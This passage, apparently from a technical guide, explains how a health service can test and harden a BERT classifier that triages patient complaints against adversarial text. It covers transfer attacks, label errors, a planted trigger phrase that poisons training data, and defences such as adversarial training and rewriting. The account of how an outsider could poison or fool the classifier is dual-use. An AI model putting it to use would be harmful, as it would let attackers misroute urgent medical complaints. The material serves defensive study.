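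Replaying both sets on the directly trained model is a better check, because that model never saw the reviews. Suppose the service does this, again leaving out complaints that the model mislabels from the start, and the parent-made texts succeed 50% of the time and the other set 44%. The parent-made texts are then only 6 points more effective, so the remaining 9 points of the excess probably come from the review training. Some of the 6 points may also be inherited, since the directly trained model and the parent both started from plain BERT.

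The choice of control can also create or hide an excess. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences between two attacking models trained in a similar way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which reports experiments on images, warns that a permissive test can overestimate genuine transferability, and that the choice of attacking model alone can produce high rates. The service should train at least three controls with different seeds. The parent's 60% stands out if the controls' texts succeed 41%, 45% and 49% of the time, but not if one control reaches 59%.

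An excess does not show that transfer made the classifier more fragile overall, because a model can inherit some weaknesses and lose others. The service still needs the direct attacks on both models to decide which is easier to fool.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how often an outsider's attack would succeed. Suppose a claims firm can fool its own copy of the parent on half of its clients' complaints, and 60% of those texts also fool the service's model. The firm then succeeds on about 30% of complaints without querying the service's model. If it used an unrelated model and 45% of the texts transferred, it would succeed on about 22%, so keeping the parent secret would offer only modest protection. In practice, the firm can download plain BERT but not the service's review-trained version. It would have to fine-tune BERT on whatever similar texts it could find, which the third control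 in the table above reasonably approximates.

Staff can trace the inherited weaknesses further by examining the 50 complaints on which only the parent-made version worked. Suppose 18 of these versions depend on replacing "breath", a word that appears in the reviews almost exclusively in urgent cases. The service can retrain the parent without the reviews containing that word, fine-tune it on the complaints again, and test the same texts. If the 18 stop working while the control-made texts succeed about as often as before, those reviews were probably the source of the weakness.

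## Checking the labels and the perturbed texts

So far the health service has assumed that its labels are correct, that its unaltered complaints are free of noise and that nobody has tampered with its training data. Staff also have not yet read most of the altered complaints the attacks produced. A problem with the labels, the training data or either set of complaints can change a measured success rate even if the classifier stays the same.

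### How many labels are wrong

Label error rates in published collections vary widely, partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) rechecked three sets of tweets and reports that 31.7% of the labels were wrong in a set about topics such as atheism and feminism, 23.3% in one on sentiment and 48.7% in one on hate speech. But the paper applied its own guidelines, under which the label of a slur can depend on whether the writer is attacking someone, quoting the word or reclaiming it. Some of the original annotators may have followed different rules.

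Errors can remain in datasets for small languages because few people have looked for them. Ehsan and Solorio (2026), in *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, estimated how many names annotators had missed in three training sets by searching all three for unmarked copies of names marked in the Urdu set. The estimates were 19.9% of the names in Urdu, 7.3% in Shahmukhi (Western Punjabi) and 10.6% in Sindhi, including 60% of the names of organisations in Sindhi. The search ignored context, so it probably also counted some words that weren't names where they occurred. Test sets have errors too. *Swivuriso* (2025) describes how native speakers corrected inaccuracies in FLORES, which is used to evaluate translation, for four African languages.

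The service can't borrow any of these rates, so it has to relabel a random sample of its own complaints. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 scanned documents, has categories for label problems that would help. A label is "wrong" if another class fits instead, and "mixed" if both fit, as when one letter reports chest pain and a lost parking permit. It is "unknown" if no class fits, as with a thank-you letter in the wrong folder, and "unsure" if the reviewers can't settle it. Staff can correct only the wrong labels, and for the others they need to write a clearer rule or remove the complaint from the test.

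### Twenty wrong labels in 200

Suppose 20 of the 200 test labels are wrong and the classifier is truly right on 170 complaints, or 85%. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, the complaints divide like this:

| | Classifier truly right | Classifier truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| Label wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The test counts an answer as right if it matches the label. That gives 153 + 3 = 156 right answers, or 78%. In general, with two classes, a true accuracy of $a$ and a share $e$ of wrong labels, measured accuracy is

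$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

Random label errors shrink the measured difference between two models. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 3 points from the reviews would appear as 2.4.

Suppose an attack flips 40% of the classifier's truly right answers and 80% of its truly wrong ones, which tend to have narrower margins. Of the 170 truly right answers, 102 survive, so the true accuracy under attack is 51%. But the service attacks the 156 complaints that the classifier appears to get right. The attack flips about 61 of the 153 answers that are truly right and 2 or 3 of the 3 that are truly wrong. About 92 apparently right answers remain, so the measured accuracy under attack is 46%. The measured attack success rate is 40.8%, close to the true 40%.

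The attack success rate remains reliable because the attack skips 17 of the 20 mislabelled complaints, which look like errors by the classifier. Each of the other three can still be misleading. If a clerk has recorded an urgent complaint as routine and the classifier agrees, an edit that changes the classifier's answer to "urgent" counts as a successful attack, even though it corrects the classifier.

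Of the 44 answers marked as errors in the test, 17 (39%) are due to wrong labels, even though only 10% of all the labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found label errors similarly concentrated in image tests built from pictures on which models fail. It estimated that 47% of the labels were wrong in an audited part of one such test. Staff with little time should therefore recheck those 44 complaints first.

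If they relabel only the complaints on which label and classifier disagree, they will correct 17 labels but miss the 3 that agree with the classifier's mistakes, and measured accuracy will rise to 86.5%, slightly too high. They should also relabel some of the complaints on which label and classifier agree. They also cannot estimate the overall error rate from suspicious cases. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) gives this warning about its own audit of 240 emotion labels, 180 of which were selected because they looked doubtful.

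### When the parent supplies the labels

Label errors do more harm when they come from a model related to the one under test. Suppose the service saves time by letting the review-trained model propose labels for the 200 test complaints, and staff only skim the results. The 20 wrong labels are now that model's mistakes. The transferred model started from the same weights, so it might repeat 16 of them, while the directly trained model matches only 3 by chance. If both models are truly right on 170 complaints and equally easy to fool, the test gives these results:

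| | True value for both models | Measured, directly trained | Measured, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 78% | 91% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| Accuracy under attack | 51% | 46% | 51% |

The two models are equally good, but transfer now seems to raise clean accuracy by 13 points while making the classifier slightly easier to fool. Random label errors wouldn't create this difference, because they would affect both models alike.

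Unevenly distributed label errors have distorted at least one comparison of models. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test in which models answer yes-or-no questions about images, and some models fell to the bottom of the ranking after the correction. For the health service, the safest course is for staff to label the test complaints without seeing any model's suggestion.

### Noise in the unaltered complaints

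The unaltered complaints probably contain typos already. Suppose 40 of the 200 do, and the classifier is right on 28 of those (70%) and on 132 of the other 160 (82.5%), which makes 80% overall. If the service then adds a random typo to every complaint and accuracy is 70% in both groups, the measured loss is 10 points, but the loss on complaints that had no typos is 12.5 points. The service can mark the 40 complaints and report their results separately. It shouldn't correct the spelling in its test set, because future complainants will make similar mistakes.

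Urdu, Shahmukhi and Sindhi writers use spaces to give letters the right shape and may omit them elsewhere, so the same sentence can be spaced in several ways. Ehsan and Solorio found spacing errors in all three of their collections. One Urdu sentence produced 21 tokens in its original form and 17 after correction, with words such as "Karachi" split differently. A test that adds or removes spaces in such a language would partly repeat what ordinary writers already do.

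People from elsewhere can mistake dialect for noise. The Welsh for "now" is usually "rŵan" in the north and "nawr" in the south, and a spelling corrector built around one form might treat the other as a mistake. If all the test complaints come from the south, the service can't tell how well its classifier handles northern ones.

Duplicates make the baseline accuracy too high. When a claims firm reuses a template, nearly identical complaints can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose the classifier labels 160 of 200 test complaints correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If 20 of those 160 are near-copies of training complaints and the other 180 test complaints are not, its accuracy on those 180 is 140/180, or 78%. The service should search for complaints that share long runs of words and keep each group of copies on the same side of every split.

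### A few tampered examples

An attacker who can add texts to a small training set may need only a few. Ordinary training weights each text equally in the average loss, so 12 complaints carry 2% of the weight in a set of 600 but only 0.1% in a set of 12,000. Suppose the claims firm sends in 12 urgent complaints that all include the phrase "as a matter of record", and staff correctly label them urgent. Suppose also that the phrase appears in 2% of other complaints, and that half of those are urgent.

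| Training set | Urgent complaints with the phrase | Routine complaints with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 600 complaints plus the firm's 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 12,000 complaints plus the firm's 12 | 132 | 120 |

The phrase looks like a good sign of urgency in the small set but carries almost no information in the large one. If the model is trained on the small set, the firm can later add the phrase to routine complaints to move them up the queue. A larger set alone doesn't prevent this, because extra data won't weaken the link between a phrase and urgency if no honest complainant uses that phrase.

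Rechecking the labels doesn't reveal this kind of tampering, because every label is right. Staff can instead list the phrases that occur almost entirely in one class and check who sent those texts. They should do the same for the 12,000 reviews, since the transferred model may keep a cue it learned from them.

Faulty training data can measurably harm a model even without an attacker. Ehsan and Solorio corrected the test sets by hand, then filled in missing names and corrected the spacing in the training data. Models trained on the repaired data scored 4.0 F1 points higher on Urdu and 1.4 points higher on each of the other two languages. An attacker might do more damage with fewer examples by choosing them for their effect.

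### How many altered texts keep their label

In the paper that introduced AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, report that around 90% of automatically generated adversarial texts changed the original meaning or misled human readers. Their detailed figures don't support so high a share, because software removed most of the texts before anyone read them. For every 100 film reviews altered by word-level attacks, the results were:

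| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Dropped because they didn't also fool two other models | 61.5 |
| Dropped because more than 15% of the words had changed | 16.0 |
| Dropped because fewer than four of five readers agreed | 8.1 |
| Dropped because readers agreed on a different label | 3.9 |
| Kept | 10.4 |

Readers saw about 22 of every 100 altered reviews and rejected 12 of them, just over half. The 61.5 of every 100 that failed to fool other models may have been valid. Across the five tasks, readers rejected between 53% and 71% of the texts they saw.

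Of the film reviews they saw, readers rejected about 22% of those with TextBugger's typos and 63% of those with TextFooler's synonyms.

Wang and colleagues used crowd workers who had first labelled at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. They had five workers label each altered text and kept the text only if at least four chose the original label. On unaltered texts, qualified workers were right 89.2% of the time for film reviews and 80.4% of the time for MNLI. If workers made mistakes independently, about 9% of unaltered reviews and about 25% of unaltered MNLI texts would fail to get four correct votes. Some of the rejected texts were therefore probably no less clear than the originals.

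The obvious remedy is to have readers label unaltered texts as well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 people and nine word-level attacks on English reviews. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Without the unaltered reviews, the attacks would have seemed to cause all of the 28% disagreement.

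These two figures give a rough estimate of $v$, the share of altered reviews that were valid. Suppose readers make mistakes equally often on every review whose class is clear. If each invalid review clearly belongs to the other class, then

$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1-v),$$

which gives $v \approx 78\%$. If invalid reviews are so muddled that readers can only guess, 0.5 replaces 0.112 and $v$ is about 56%.

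Readers gave the original label to 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, not significantly less than for unaltered reviews, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE, little better than guessing. This makes it more likely that changes in meaning contributed to BAE's high success rate on Bangla in *destroR*, although these reviews were in a different language. The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether readers kept the original label, so AdvGLUE's 15% limit on altered words may have removed many valid texts.

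TextFooler's good result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Morris and colleagues that its filters needed drastic tightening. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked how well the altered reviews kept their meaning, and TextFooler averaged only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. A film review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative, but a similar loss could change whether a complaint is urgent, since that may depend on a single symptom.

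### What an automatic check removes

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, used language models to check altered texts. They tested models that choose among options supplied with each request. Two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each altered text without seeing the reference answer, and a flip passed the check only if both gave that answer. The effect on the attack success rate varied enormously:

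| Task | Model attacked | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Choosing a passage when negation matters (NevIR) | KEV | 80.5% | 7.3% |
| Detecting injected instructions (PromptShield) | KEV | 13.8% | 13.8% |

KEV seemed harder to fool than AutoTrust on film reviews before the check, but easier after it. The sets are small (KEV's two SST-2 figures correspond to 33 and 16 of 47 reviews), so the reversal may be chance, but it shows why the service must review flips from both of its models. The service also can't use a correction factor from another task, since the check removed about 90% of the successful attacks on one task and none on another.

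Some labels flip without any edit to the text. Lan and colleagues ran unaltered requests eight times each on Jev, the model on which they had built the attacks. Jev made at least one error on 10% of the security incidents it had first judged correctly, and none on the film reviews. A service that tests a prompted model also needs to repeat unaltered requests, so that it doesn't attribute such errors to the edits.

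The checked rates could be too low, because an edit that misleads the target model may also mislead one of the two checking models, causing the check to reject a valid text. For the final collection, Lan and colleagues also compared each altered text with its original, and people made the final decision. They also rejected edits that changed facts without changing the correct label.

### Language models as reviewers

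A language model can read every altered complaint in minutes, but its reliability on one collection poorly predicts its reliability on another. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two models together flagged an estimated 65% of the wrong labels in one group of images and only 7% in another. Untrained people aren't necessarily more reliable. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that a language model alone outperformed crowd annotators who lacked substantial training or expertise in labelling images, while people and a model together outperformed both.

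*JuICE* (2026) offers a sensible way of combining them. It studied cultural and linguistic errors in responses written by language models, with 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Both the native speakers and two language models marked suspected errors, and the models were used partly to catch what people had missed. A suspected error entered the final collection only if all the human validators agreed that it was an error. The health service could likewise use a model to flag doubtful complaints and leave the decision to staff.

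Reviewers should read a Welsh complaint in Welsh. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers sometimes changed the labels first given to responses in their language, and the paper suggests that machine translation may distort people's judgement. In some languages, its language-model labelling scored up to 0.04 higher in F1 when the instructions were in English and the example phrases were in the language itself. Neither this work nor *JuICE* tested adversarial text, so the service would have to measure how reliable a model is on altered Welsh complaints before depending on it.

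### A review for two experts

If a nurse and a complaints officer can each spare an afternoon, they can review enough flips to estimate how many are valid, though they can't read every flip from every training run.

1. Draw 50 of the transferred model's 80 flips at random, and 50 of the directly trained model's 64. Choosing the oddest-looking texts would exaggerate the share that is invalid.
2. Add 30 unaltered complaints that both models labelled correctly, and 10 complaints with a deliberately changed label, such as the one that swaps "fit" for "tantrum".
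3. Shuffle all 140 and show only the text and the labelling rules. Hide the original, the recorded label and the models' answers. If the sample contains two versions of one complaint, give them to different readers.
4. Let readers answer "urgent", "routine" or "can't tell".
5. Have both readers label the same 40 texts and divide the rest between them, which makes 90 texts each.

The 40 shared texts measure agreement. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who guess will often coincide, so researchers usually report kappa:

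$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 34 of the 40 texts and each calls half of the texts urgent, $p_o$ is 0.85, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. Wang and colleagues treat 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. On their altered film reviews, kappa was 0.26 before filtering and 0.52 afterwards. A filter that keeps only the texts on which readers agree raises kappa automatically, so the service should calculate kappa before discarding any texts. A low value may mean that the attack has made the texts unclear or that the rules for "urgent" are unclear, and agreement on the 30 unaltered complaints helps to tell which.

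Having one person do nearly all the work is even cheaper. Ehsan and Solorio had one annotator revise their evaluation sets and compared that person's labels with a linguist's on 100 sentences from each set. Kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, though annotators would probably agree less on urgency than on names.

### Correcting the success rate

Suppose the readers give the original label to 30 of the transferred model's 50 sampled flips. Its raw attack success rate of 48% then becomes

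$$0.48 \times \frac{30}{50} = 0.288,$$

or about 29%. The 95% Wilson interval for 30 out of 50 is 46% to 72%, so the corrected rate lies between about 22% and 35%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 48% as well widens this to roughly 21% to 37%.

The correction can change the comparison between the models. If 40 of the directly trained model's 50 sampled flips are valid, its raw rate of 40% falls to 32%, and the transferred model now looks harder to fool by 3 points. That difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the service couldn't claim that either model is more robust.

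"Can't tell" answers need separate treatment. If 6 of the 20 rejected flips received that answer, counting them as valid would raise the corrected rate from 29% to 35%. The main figure remains 29% because a text that competent readers can't classify isn't valid by the definition used here, but reporting both rates shows how much the result depends on the doubtful cases.

The controls help to correct for the readers' own mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used a formula for wrong image labels that also works for invalid flips. If readers reject a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the flips, wrongly reject a share $f_w$ of the unaltered complaints and wrongly accept a share $f_c$ of those with a changed label, the estimated share of invalid flips is

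$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}.$$

Suppose the readers reject 6 of the 30 unaltered complaints and accept 1 of the 10 changed ones. If they also reject 40% of the flips, $p$ is 0.20/0.70, or 29%. The valid share rises from 60% to 71%, and the corrected success rate from 29% to 34%. The correction can also raise the estimated error rate. The annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* never rejected a correct label but missed 29% of the wrong ones, so the raw figure understated the errors. Ten changed complaints give the service only a rough estimate of $f_c$.

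If repeated training produces hundreds of flips, a language model can check them all while the experts read a sample. Suppose the model flags 45% of all the flips as invalid. In the experts' sample, it flags 80% of the invalid flips and 20% of the valid ones. The estimated invalid share is (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 42%. This estimate is reliable only if the two flagging rates are far apart. With rates of 7% and 1%, as on one set of images in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the denominator is 0.06, and a change of one percentage point in the share flagged would move the estimate by 17 points.

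Even a carefully corrected rate may understate how easy the classifier is to fool, because when readers reject the version at which TextFooler stopped, another substitute might still have produced a valid flip. The service should remove the faulty substitutes from its list, resume the search on the rejected complaints and review the new flips. Both models should get the same number of further attempts.

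## Making a transferred model more robust and testing it again

If the corrected success rates are still too high, the health service can change the parent model, the fine-tuning, the training data or the text that reaches the classifier. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from images, or from tests in which nobody searched for errors.

### A parent trained to resist attack

Adversarial training is slow and needs many labelled examples, so it would be convenient to do it once, on the source domain. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues tried this with images in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze all but the final layer, and trained a new final layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack was 17.7%, compared with 0% when the original network was trained normally, but accuracy on clean images was 72.1%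 instead of 83.1%.

Full fine-tuning could win back clean accuracy, but it tends to erase what made the parent robust. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the parent's representations:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g_0(x)\rVert_2.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $g(x)$ is the network's current representation of an input, $g_0(x)$ is the robust parent's representation of the same input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

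| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Parent frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned, $\lambda = 0.0000001$ | 89.1% | 0.6% |

With $\lambda = 0.005$, the network's clean accuracy was 7 points higher than the frozen version's, and its accuracy under attack was almost as high. The attack still turned nearly four fifths of its correct answers into wrong ones.

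The results with little data are more encouraging for the health service. Shafahi and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet model and varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. With very few images, training only a final layer on ordinary images gave higher accuracy, both on clean images and under attack, than fine-tuning on adversarial images. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust network but took about three times as much computation.

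The equivalent for text would be to train adversarially on the 12,000 reviews, then fine-tune on the 600 complaints with the penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so the service could also apply it to unlabelled complaints. But nobody has shown that the image results carry over to text.

Robust training is also used to improve transfer between languages. A multilingual parent gives a word and its translation similar but not identical representations. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (Huang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) treats this difference as if it were an adversarial perturbation. If $E$ represents an English sentence and $E + \delta$ its translation, transfer fails when a small $\delta$ changes the output of the classifier $f$, so that $f(E + \delta) \neq f(E)$. A classifier that tolerates small changes to English representations should therefore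 make fewer mistakes in other languages.

Multilingual BERT was fine-tuned on English alone, in four ways, and its accuracy was averaged over all the test languages, including English. In PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and XNLI is a multilingual version of MNLI.

| Training on English | PAWS-X, 7 languages | XNLI, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 66.0% |
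| Worst-case shifts of the representations | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Random shifts of the representations | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Extra copies with English synonyms | 85.4% | 67.6% |

The synonym copies helped most where transfer was weak. On PAWS-X, they raised accuracy in Korean from 74.2% to 78.3%. On XNLI, they raised accuracy in Urdu from 57.7% to 60.9% but lowered it in English from 82.3% to 81.0%. Worst-case shifts, the method closest to defending against an attack, lowered accuracy in Thai from 53.0% to 50.6%.

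All of these figures measure accuracy on clean text. They support adding synonym copies, which need no Welsh dictionary, when a service transfers a classifier from English reviews to Welsh complaints, but they don't show that the copies would make the Welsh classifier harder to fool.

### Training on the worst version of each complaint

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each text:

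$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

As before, $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum plays the attacker and the outer minimum adjusts the model. Running TextFooler on every complaint at every training step would take far too long, so many methods shift the words' embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. If $e$ holds the embeddings of a complaint, one update in its simplest form is

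$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e L(f_\theta(e), y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(e + \delta), y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each number in $e$ moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

Each shift is tiny, but all of them raise the loss. BERT represents a 20-token complaint as 15,360 numbers. If the loss changes by 0.01 per unit change in each number, and each number shifts by $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the chosen shifts together raise the loss by about 0.015. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically changing the loss by only about 0.0001.

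In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen and colleagues propose SDBN, which combines this update with LoRA, adapters or BitFit. Its three versions have different permitted sets.

| Version | Permitted set | How it picks the worst member |
|---|---|---|
| SDBN | All shifts of the embeddings up to $\varepsilon$ | One step along the gradient, as above |
| SDBN-h | All versions with one character edit of a randomly chosen type, such as a deletion | Uses the gradient to estimate which version raises the loss most |
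| SDBN-p | Five or ten versions written by a language model | Runs the model on every version |

A typo can move the embeddings much further than $\varepsilon$. When "card" is misspelled as "crd", for example, the tokeniser splits it into "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are very different from that of "card". For this reason, SDBN-h adds typos to part of each training batch and applies the ordinary shifts to the rest.

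Adding SDBN changed clean accuracy by these amounts, with BERT as the parent:

| Share of training data | Banking77, LoRA | Banking77, adapters | Banking77, BitFit | IMDB, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 20% | +2.3 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| 10% | +6.4 | +2.2 | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| 5% | +7.0 | +5.0 | +3.9 | +0.6 |

The gain grew with less data on the bank questions, which have 77 classes, but stayed at about half a point on the film reviews, which have two. The complaint classifier also has two classes, so it may benefit about as little.

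In a low-resource test with another parent model, DeBERTa-v3, SDBN raised LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 points on clean questions, 18.8 on questions with a replaced word, 18.7 with a deleted word and 17.1 with swapped words. The higher clean accuracy could account for all the gains on altered questions, so the test doesn't show that the model became less fragile. With full fine-tuning, SDBN raised clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works better when fewer parameters can change. LoRA without SDBN may also have had more of the task left to learn.

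SDBN-h left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so its results are better evidence of robustness. On the word pairs described earlier, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% with a deleted character and from 56.8% to 62.8% with two swapped characters, while ordinary SDBN gained less than half a point on either. On questions about Wikipedia passages, SDBN-p with 200 training examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean questions and from 47.4% to 69.0% on questions with keyboard typos. The share of its clean score that the model kept under typos rose from 82% to 95%.

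SDBN slows training moderately. A training step with LoRA took 116 milliseconds without SDBN, 163 with it, 171 with SDBN-h and 212 with SDBN-p, and memory use barely increased. But the tests used random noise, so the robustness gains may not hold against an adversary who searches for the most damaging typo.

### Defended models under attack

Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, once normally and once with adversarial samples making up 10% of the training data. They then attacked the final model from each run with A2T on all three subjects.

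| Subject | Clean accuracy, without → with | Attack success rate, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (first) | 69.9% → 69.8% | 21.6% → 25.3% | 55.0% → 52.5% |
| Political bias | 62.4% → 68.2% | 29.7% → 28.2% | 45.2% → 48.9% |
| Gender bias (last) | 70.6% → 68.6% | 33.1% → 26.4% | 47.3% → 50.3% |

The defence helped on gender bias, which the model had learned last, but did harm on hate speech, which it had learned first. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by only 1.5 points. Turbal and colleagues write that the defence works especially well on the first dataset, but by the end of training it did harm there.

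The paper's appendix extends the test to TextFooler and six other models, but its figures are hard to trust. GPT-2-large has identical TextFooler results with and without the defence. BERT's accuracy without the defence is exactly 23.83 points lower under TextFooler than under A2T in all six measurements, and with the defence it is exactly 20.92 points lower each time. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount, so the tables may contain an error, which could also affect the A2T results above.

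*destroR* trained its Bangla classifiers on adversarial texts from either one attack or all of them. The matrix shows the attack success rate after this training, averaged over five models and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
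| One-hot word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all types gave the lowest rate in every row, though it tied for lowest in one. But it may also have given the models more adversarial texts, so variety isn't the only possible explanation. Training on paraphrases was the least effective of the three regimes, even against paraphrases. With one random seed, a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

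The matrix shows that the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of training texts. BAE succeeded against 40.2% of the correct answers from MuRIL, a model pretrained on Indian languages, and 64.2% of those from BanglishBERT. This 24-point gap is more than five times the largest gap between training regimes. The matrix leaves out undefended models and clean accuracies, so it can't show how much adversarial training improved robustness or reduced clean accuracy.

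Learn2Weight, Datta's defence for Amazon reviews, trains a second network to predict how the classifier's weights should change for text from a neighbouring domain. A claims firm's altered complaints come from the domain the classifier is already built for, so the second network might not predict any correction.

### Unlabelled complaints and rewritten text

The service may have hundreds of unlabelled complaints. In experiments by Nookala and colleagues, combining several prompts with unlabelled texts made a model trained on few labels perform nearly as well on perturbed text as a fully fine-tuned one. An ensemble could also be harder to attack, since one edit has to fool several models at once. But if the models all started from the same parent model, an edit that exploits an inherited weakness may fool them all.

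Another remedy leaves the classifier alone and repairs the text before it arrives. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a rewriter called ATINTER to undo an attack's edits. They started from T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and ran TextFooler on a classifier's training texts to collect examples. The earlier attack on the complaint about breathlessness would supply three training pairs:

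| Input to the rewriter | Desired output |
|---|---|
| …short of air since his operation… | …short of breath since his operation… |
| …short of air since his procedure… | …short of breath since his operation… |
| …short of breath since his operation… | The same text, unchanged |

The first pair is included because TextFooler's intermediate edits also push the classifier towards a mistake, even if they don't yet change its answer. The last pair teaches the rewriter to leave text unchanged when it hasn't been attacked.

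On short film reviews, the attack success rate against ATINTER was more than 4 points lower than against the best earlier defence. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the earlier defence. Gupta and colleagues then placed the same rewriter, without retraining it, in front of a news classifier and report that robustness improved by more than 10%. The service could therefore train a rewriter on its 12,000 reviews and use it on a small domain such as complaints.

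Rewriting is a particular risk in medicine because a rewriter trained on reviews might replace an unfamiliar symptom with a more common word and so change how urgent the complaint appears. The service should have staff read a sample of rewritten complaints, including ones that no attack has altered. Rewriting also requires the service to run a second model on every complaint for as long as it uses the classifier.

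### How a retest misleads

It is easy to overrate a defence when the test uses the same perturbations as the training. SDBN-h was trained on deleted and swapped characters, and its best results came from tests with those same changes. This is a fair test for a service that expects such typos, but it gives little information about robustness to synonym substitution.

An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Shafahi and colleagues stacked extra layers on a normally trained ImageNet parent model and tested it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% with no extra hidden layers to 6.6% with five, although the network had never been trained to resist attacks. They suspected that the deeper network fitted its training images so perfectly that the loss barely responded to small changes, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. When they switched to an attack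 whose loss doesn't flatten out, accuracy fell back to 0%.

A2T also uses gradients, so it could fail against a defended complaint classifier in the same way. If a defence stops A2T but not TextFooler, which needs no gradients, the defence has probably hidden the weakness without removing it.

A drop in clean accuracy can cancel out the benefit of a lower attack success rate. The undefended transferred model labelled 166 of 200 complaints correctly, and the attack flipped 80 of them. Suppose that after heavy adversarial training the model labels 148 correctly and the attack flips 59. The attack success rate falls from 48% to 40%, but accuracy under attack rises only from 43% to 44.5%, and clean accuracy drops by 9 points. The defended model would give more correct answers overall only if attackers altered at least 86% of incoming complaints.

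Tuning a defence on the test data can also make it look better than it is. SDBN's accuracy depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 Banking77 questions, Cohen and colleagues measured 66.4% accuracy for LoRA without SDBN, 72.9% with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 63.0% with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. They report the same 72.9% as SDBN's result, so they may have chosen $\varepsilon$ on the test questions. If the service tried ten equally robust versions on about 160 attacked complaints and their errors were independent, the best would look about 6 points more robust than it is. Testing all ten on the same complaints would make their errors partly shared, which would reduce this overestimate but not eliminate it.

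### A retest with unseen and adapted attacks

The service can guard against these problems with the following procedure:

1. Split the complaints into training and test sets before altering any, so that no version of a test complaint enters training. Split the staff's substitutes too. For "fit", the model might train on "seizure" and face "convulsion" in the test.
2. Choose $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and the number of passes by cross-validation on the training complaints, then stop changing the model.
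3. Run a new search against both the undefended and the defended model, with the same limits on edits and queries.
4. Add an attack of a kind that training left out, such as typos if the model trained on synonyms.
5. Adapt at least one attack to the defence.
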